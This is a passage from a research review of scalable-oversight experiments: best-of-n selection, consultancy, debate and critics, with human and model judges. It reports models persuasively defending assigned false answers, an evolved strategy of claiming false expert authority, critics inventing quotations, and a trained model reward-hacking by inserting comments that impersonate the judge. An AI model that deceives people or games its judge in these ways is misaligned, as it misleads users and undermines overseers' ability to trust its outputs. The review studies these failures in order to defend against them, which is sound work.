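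Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Two saw the model's reasoning, one in full and the other as a summary. The last two saw an explanation that a second model had written afterwards. For one group it gave reasons to believe the answer, and for the other it gave reasons for and against. The last column of the table shows right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted, a simple measure of how well each group told them apart.

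| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Every kind of explanation that Palod and colleagues tested widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did, by making people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided reasons increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by just 4 points. These figures don't support as sharp a contrast as Palod and colleagues draw. They conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing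 them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong.

People accepted wrong answers least often when shown the two-sided explanation, which matters most when such mistakes are harmful. But with about 100 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, the 7-point advantage over showing nothing could be due to chance, as could the improvements in the last column. The experiment suggests that arguments can help people who can't solve a problem, but it is too small to rank the kinds of argument.

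Readers also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They found the one-sided reasons helpful 83% of the time, although a different model had written them afterwards, and the full reasoning helpful 57% of the time. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their verdicts were less accurate when they found it helpful (56% correct) than when they didn't (67%). Most of the answers whose reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong.

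Bad reasoning was therefore a useful warning, and selecting for persuasiveness would tend to remove that warning. In open-answer selection, though, a clearer draft might also have a better answer, so the net effect could be helpful or harmful. Palod and colleagues didn't select among drafts, so their results can't show which.

### When people can look at the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Unlike participants in the previous study, who had nothing to check the explanations against, these participants could open the two documents on which the system had based its verdict. They then either used the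 verdict or said that the claim needed more research.

One group saw no explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the system's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% |

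The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdicts. All three groups used about twice as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones, a much clearer separation than in Palod's experiment. Participants said they relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source.

Every group had the documents, so we can't tell whether they explain this result. The claims may also have been easier to judge than entrance-exam problems, and asking for more research is an easier choice than calling an answer wrong.

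In the experiment, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim without an explanation, but only 55% to 57% did with one. Checking less saves effort if the explanation is faithful to the documents. But if a system picks explanations because they are convincing, readers may stop checking when they most need to. Nobody had picked the explanations in this experiment, and people apparently still read enough to avoid being misled more often.

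The documents were also one click away, in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time, so their results probably show the most that evidence can help.

### Assistants that are always wrong

A person who keeps using the same assistant can also judge its arguments by remembering how often it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

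In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 advised students, arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, it always defended the right answer to some students and always the wrong answer to others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often it persuaded them. In the first two experiments, this fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of. In the third, it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so GPT-4.5 always argued for a wrong answer.

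| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Persuaded by an assistant with four right answers | Persuaded by an assistant with four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

People started with high trust and became more sceptical of the bad assistant only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference to their trust. Users of best-of-n usually don't get this feedback either.

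All the participants committed to an answer before they heard the assistant, but this apparently gave them little protection. Even in the third experiment, where their initial answers were correct and their confidence averaged 95%, the assistant persuaded 42% of those who talked to it. Unlike Zhou's judges, who also committed first, these participants were free to change their minds.

In the third experiment, though, arguing made both true and false answers more persuasive, but it helped the true ones much more. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a message claiming that a given answer was correct. In the first four rounds without feedback, this message persuaded people who disagreed with it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In conversation, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it defended a true answer and 48% when it defended a false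 one.

That advantage depends on what the listener already knows. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements from all four experiments in which the assistant's record could not account for the difference. The models persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71%. The estimated advantage of true answers was about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident, mainly because confident people who were right were harder to mislead. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the research on groups, in which correct answers prevailed when listeners could recognise them.

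### Human and model persuaders

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, who also argued for assigned answers. Participants, this time recruited online, learned the right answer after each conversation. They chose GPT-5's answer at the end of 83% of its conversations, compared with 65% for the human persuaders.

In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Suppose the assigned answer is equally likely to be true or false. Then the share of persuaded people who end up with the right answer is

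65 / (65 + 33) ≈ 66% for human persuaders

78 / (78 + 63) ≈ 55% for GPT-5.

The model was more persuasive than the humans, but being persuaded by it was a weaker sign that the answer was right. The size of this contrast is uncertain, because the advantage of arguing for the truth did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the model and the humans. The contrast may exist partly because the humans were bad at defending answers they didn't believe. When they argued for a false answer they had earlier rejected, they succeeded only 26% of the time.

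GPT-4.5 had also sometimes revealed that its assigned answer was false. Over the four experiments, the models abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true. One false answer, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, was so hard to defend that the models gave it up 54% of the time. When a model gave up its position in a disagreement, it persuaded the participant only 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise. GPT-5 never gave up a position in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the questions that caused the most trouble, but they think GPT-5 was also better at following its instructions.

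A system that sampled several replies and had a judge keep the most persuasive one would have much the same effect as a more obedient model. If a model defending a false answer admitted the mistake in one of twelve drafts, the judge would discard that draft first, even though it would be the most useful to the reader.

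## Does it help to select the best argument on each side?

If best-of-n discards the draft in which the model admits a mistake, someone else has to point it out. In two-sided selection, an opponent is responsible for this, and the judge reads the best argument from each side.

### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Most later work builds on an experiment by Khan and colleagues. They took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY and offered two answers to each, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not, so the judge had to rely on them as a layperson relies on experts.

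Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, then read each other's arguments before the next round. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Consultants had 300 words per round, so the judge read about as much as in a debate.

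The debaters and consultants in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. At every turn, each wrote 16 drafts, and a model that had not read the story either chose the best one.

| Help the judge received | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap. The 21 human judges in Khan and colleagues' study had passed a screening stage and gave 953 verdicts. In debates, they also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Letting the human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

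Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They created 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and gave them chess-style ratings based on a tournament. When a debater faced a copy of itself, the higher its rating, the more accurate the judge was. However, the judge was less accurate with consultants that won more often.

### Why selection helps debaters and hurts consultants

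Part of the difference is arithmetic. In 100 assigned consultancies, 50 consultants defend a wrong answer. If the judge agrees with 90 of the 100, at least 40 of those verdicts are wrong, so the judge can be right at most 60 times. As agreement approaches 100%, accuracy approaches 50%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to debate, where the judge has to side against one of the debaters.

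An invented example shows how the same arguments and the same judge can produce both trends. Suppose argument scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0.5 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In consultancy, the judge accepts any argument that scores above 0.25, halfway between the two averages. In debate, the judge picks the side with the higher score.

| Judge's rule | One draft per side | Best of 16 drafts per side |
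|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, accept above 0.25 | 60% correct | 50% correct |
| Debate, pick the higher score | 64% correct | 75% correct |

Nearly every selected argument scores above 0.25, so the consultancy judge accepts nearly all of them. The general rise in scores doesn't affect the debate judge, because both sides' scores rise equally. Selection also reduces the effect of luck. With one draft each, the correct side often loses because it happened to write a poor argument, and this is rarer with 16 drafts. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of human judges' mistakes in debates was a weak argument from the correct debater, usually a poor choice of quotations.

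A consultancy judge who knew about the selection could compensate by raising the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 1.9 would make the judge right 68% of the time. But a judge seldom knows how hard someone has searched for a convincing argument. In a debate, the judge can see from the opponent's argument what the same amount of searching can produce for the other answer.

However, the example assumes that right and wrong arguments have equally spread-out scores. If the scores of wrong arguments vary more, the tail competition that Yano and colleagues described applies to debates too, and with enough drafts the best wrong argument will usually beat the best right one. Two-sided selection therefore has no built-in guarantee. Khan's results show that the right side kept its advantage on these stories with up to about 16 drafts, after which debaters stopped becoming more persuasive. (The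 run with 32 drafts also used a more random sampling setting, which may have been to blame.)

Khan and colleagues suggest honesty training in commercial models as another reason for the consultants' trend. Models trained this way already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection can improve the arguments for wrong answers more. This can't be the whole explanation, because in debates the same kind of selection helped the correct side more.

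### What the quotations did

The correct side had a further advantage in these debates because the story made one answer true and the debaters could prove what the story said. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the judge only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy, and highest with quotations alone.

Free argument therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even though the full debates helped the judge overall. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and invented quotations less often, so the persuasiveness ratings partly measured the ability to find real evidence, which is a much better guide to the truth than fluency.

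Khan and colleagues write that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful debates to need some equivalent of these quotations, such as trusted sources, experimental data or the output of a simulation.

### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results extend to other kinds of question, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets worked like Khan's, with a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw the same information as the debaters and was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges.

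Debate beat consultancy throughout. Kenton and colleagues consider that an easy comparison to win, since half the consultants are assigned to argue for wrong answers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites similar criticism. It is harder for debate to beat a judge working without help. Debate did so for all but the weakest judge when there was a hidden text, but on the text questions without one, results depended on the judge.

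| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

The weakest judge probably couldn't follow the arguments, and the strongest had nothing to gain from arguments written by a copy of itself. The two judges in between, where a benefit was more likely, gained little or nothing.

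Choosing the best of four arguments made the debaters more persuasive but did not make judges more accurate. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because choosing from four raises the average score by only about 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for choosing from 16. But more persuasive models also did little to improve accuracy on questions without a hidden text. A smaller experiment on grade-school mathematics, with seven debaters and four judges, found no relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy.

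One of Kenton's results is more favourable to debate. In open consultancy, where the model defends its own answer, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent has to argue for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. On the text questions without a hidden source, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. If an opponent makes the judge reject another 20% of the wrong choices, accuracy rises by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. But rejecting only 4% more of the right choices lowers it by 0.84 × 4 = 3.4 points, which cancels the gain. This may be why overall accuracy was no higher in open debate. The trade could still be worthwhile for filtering training data, where wrong answers that get through do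 lasting damage.

### Which part of a debate helps

To test the parts of debate separately, Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on QuALITY stories, with hidden texts and quotations as in Khan's experiment. The model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, a judge estimated how likely each was to win, and training made the model more likely to write speeches like the one with the higher estimate. They trained one version for debate and another for consultancy, then compared four ways of presenting the speeches on 433 questions.

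| What the judge sees | Correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, scored separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points that separate debate from ordinary consultancy come from showing the judge an argument for each answer, written by models that never saw each other's speeches. The other two might come from the replies or from the different training. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, were as informative as two-round debates. Khan and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't help their model judges, and that weaker judges became less accurate after the second round.

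This is encouraging for two-sided selection, which doesn't require the models to respond to each other. It fits less well with the original argument for debate, which depends on debaters refuting lies, and with the success of discussion among people. Arnesen's small model may just have been bad at refuting arguments.

Training made both the debaters and the consultants more persuasive. As the debaters' win rate rose from 31% to 67%, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. As the consultants improved, the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to a judge they had not used in training. The debaters who had won most with the first judge also won most with the second (a correlation of 0.98).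 For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

### Evolving strategies that win

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Pourcel and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth directly. They started with 35 short instructions for debaters, in seven families such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the least successful half of almost every family and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept instructions that won debates, and the other kept pairs of instructions that led the judge to the right answer.

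Their main measure was the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. The gap was lower with persuasion than with truth in 10 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 13.9 points. But the 13.9-point difference comes from an experiment with three training questions and three test questions. With 100 of each, persuasion had the lower gap for two of the three model sizes, by 0.6 and 3.2 points, and truth had the lower gap for the third, by 1.6 points.

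A small gap between accuracy on old and new questions also doesn't mean high accuracy. Selection for persuasion never uses the right answers, so the strategies have little opportunity to memorise them, and accuracy should be similar on both sets. A more relevant result is that strategies with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in one experiment. But in one example from Reedi and colleagues, the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations. Its successful instructions told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and claim that experts agreed with them. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use persuasion as the only objective.

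### Contested facts

People often already have strong opinions about the claims they judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each participant judged a claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which cited reference sources.

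| Participants | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical participants about equally. Its advantage over consultancy came mainly from the mainstream participants, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among sceptical participants, the advantage was not statistically significant. When a consultant disagreed with a participant, it changed their mind 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. True claims were therefore easier to argue for, but people who heard only one side were still often persuaded of false ones.

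Consultancy also left people overconfident. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

GPT-4o wrote only one argument per turn, so this experiment supports hearing both sides but doesn't test selecting the best argument on each. It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title that weaker models don't benefit in this way, while Rahman and colleagues found that model judges given human participants' profiles reached 78.5% accuracy with debates.

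### Solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment measured the accuracy of the selected answers, which matters more than the judge's verdicts to a developer who will use or train on those answers. Its experiments also replace the two fixed answers with a solution written by a proposer. A critic argues that the solution is wrong, and in some versions the proposer rebuts the critic.

The bat-and-ball drafts show how a critic can change the selection. Without a critic, the judge gave draft B (10 cents) a score of 0.90 and draft C (5 cents) 0.75. Suppose a critic writes two objections to each draft, and the judge scores the drafts again after reading each objection. The new scores are invented too.

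| Draft | Objection | New score |
|---|---|---|
| B | The explanation is too short. | 0.80 |
| B | At these prices, the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball. | 0.10 |
| C | Algebra is unnecessary here. | 0.75 |
| C | The equation counts the ball twice. | 0.55 |

Averaging over the objections gives B a score of 0.45 and C a score of 0.65, so best-of-2 now selects C, the correct draft. Using only the most damaging objection to each draft lowers the scores to 0.10 for B and 0.55 for C, and best-of-2 still selects C.

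Arcadia Alignment built a much larger tree of this kind for each question, with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That is more than 52,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the texts. A weaker open model was asked, for every branch, whether the solution was correct, and the branch's score was the probability it gave to answering "yes".

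The selection works from the ends of the tree inwards. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal critic picks the critique with the lowest score, and the ideal proposer picks the solution that does best against it:

choose a to maximise min over c of J(a, c).

A rebuttal adds another step, in which the proposer picks the reply that raises the score most. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n at each level instead of the absolute best, which allowed them to strengthen one player while leaving the others alone. They calculated the result exactly from the ranking. If N texts are ranked from worst to best and best-of-n draws from them with replacement, the text at rank r wins with probability

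(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 texts and n = 10, the top one wins about 18% of the time.

When only the judge evaluated the proposer's solutions, stronger selection lowered accuracy on programming problems while the judge's approval rose. The same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. Adding a critic removed the loss on programming and also helped with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A rebuttal round further improved accuracy on programming and ARC but lowered it on the proofs.

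Choosing stronger critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference compared with using unselected ones. In a follow-up, extra critiques helped mostly through averaging, which gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism. Selecting the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round.

The results come from only 28 questions, ten of them in programming. Thousands of samples per question make each question's result fairly precise, but they don't make the questions more representative. If selection goes from always failing on one programming problem to always solving it, the programming average rises by 10 points. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, and found similar trends on 30 others they picked at random from those it sometimes solved. They also say their method could miss a small benefit from stronger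 critics.

Debate also uses more text, which could help by itself. To check, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain there. On the formal proofs, extra thinking did better than debate.

### When a strong critique is right for the wrong reason

Results differed between problems in ways the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they could find a specific input that makes the program fail. On another problem, no critic found such an input, and selecting the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy.

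One of the successes shows that persuasiveness and correctness can be only loosely connected. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weak critique tested several small cases, concluded that the formula fitted them, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique calculated an average of 4 steps for a centre with two points attached, where the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

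The formula is wrong for this case, but the critique is wrong too. The first step reaches one of the two points. After that, every two steps have an even chance of reaching the other, which takes 4 more steps on average. The correct answer is therefore 5. The judge reached the right verdict from a false calculation. If the formula had given 5, the same critique would have counted against a correct result.

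### Training against a critic

Selecting among ten or 20 drafts puts weak pressure on arguments to be persuasive compared with training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, the same Flash model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost.

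Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points of difference, or about 45%. The stability is probably more valuable than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

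These gains depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Even with limits, critics facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and accused correct solutions of misreading the problem. Adding a rebuttal round made that judge more reliable, but the rebuttals also became more aggressive. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but critics increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

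Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that a critic which didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than having none. This seems to contradict Arcadia's finding that an unselected critic is enough. The results probably differ because a proposer can learn over many rounds of training to get past a critic that never changes, while choosing among a few drafts isn't enough to do that. Arcadia raises the same possibility.

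Just showing the judge two solutions side by side led the model to learn to exploit the judge faster than with one. But in the story debates, reading both sides together accounted for much of the benefit. One of the two answers in those debates was always right, and a model argued for each. Two solutions from the same model may both be wrong, and neither includes a critique of the other.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

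In the tournaments run by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Some of this advantage may come from the models' training rather than from the answer being correct. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and rewrote the instructions to reduce this. Models that follow such instructions more closely, as GPT-5 did with human listeners, may lose less persuasiveness when they argue for something false.

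The judge's own knowledge also contributes to the advantage of arguing for the right answer. In Kenton's debates, that advantage was clearest on questions without a hidden text, where debate helped judges least. This is probably because the judges often leaned towards the right answer already.

The advantage helps most when the defender can point to something the judge can check but wouldn't have found alone, such as a sentence in a story or an input that breaks a program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both miss the flaw, the critic gives the judge more to read but no new evidence.

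A wrong argument can also be too long or complicated for an honest opponent to locate the error, even if the opponent is sure there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, after work by Beth Barnes in 2020. False objections create the same difficulty for a correct answer, because a one-sentence objection can take a page to answer. Word limits reduce this problem for the judge, but they also restrict the honest side. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever it was, the critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions accurately.

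Finally, the story debates guaranteed that one side was right, but a model's own drafts may all be wrong. If its drafts for the bat-and-ball problem contain only 10 cents and 15 cents, two-sided selection will pick the best defence of each. The judge may then correctly reject 15 cents, because the pair would cost $1.30, and accept 10 cents, even though the correct answer is 5.
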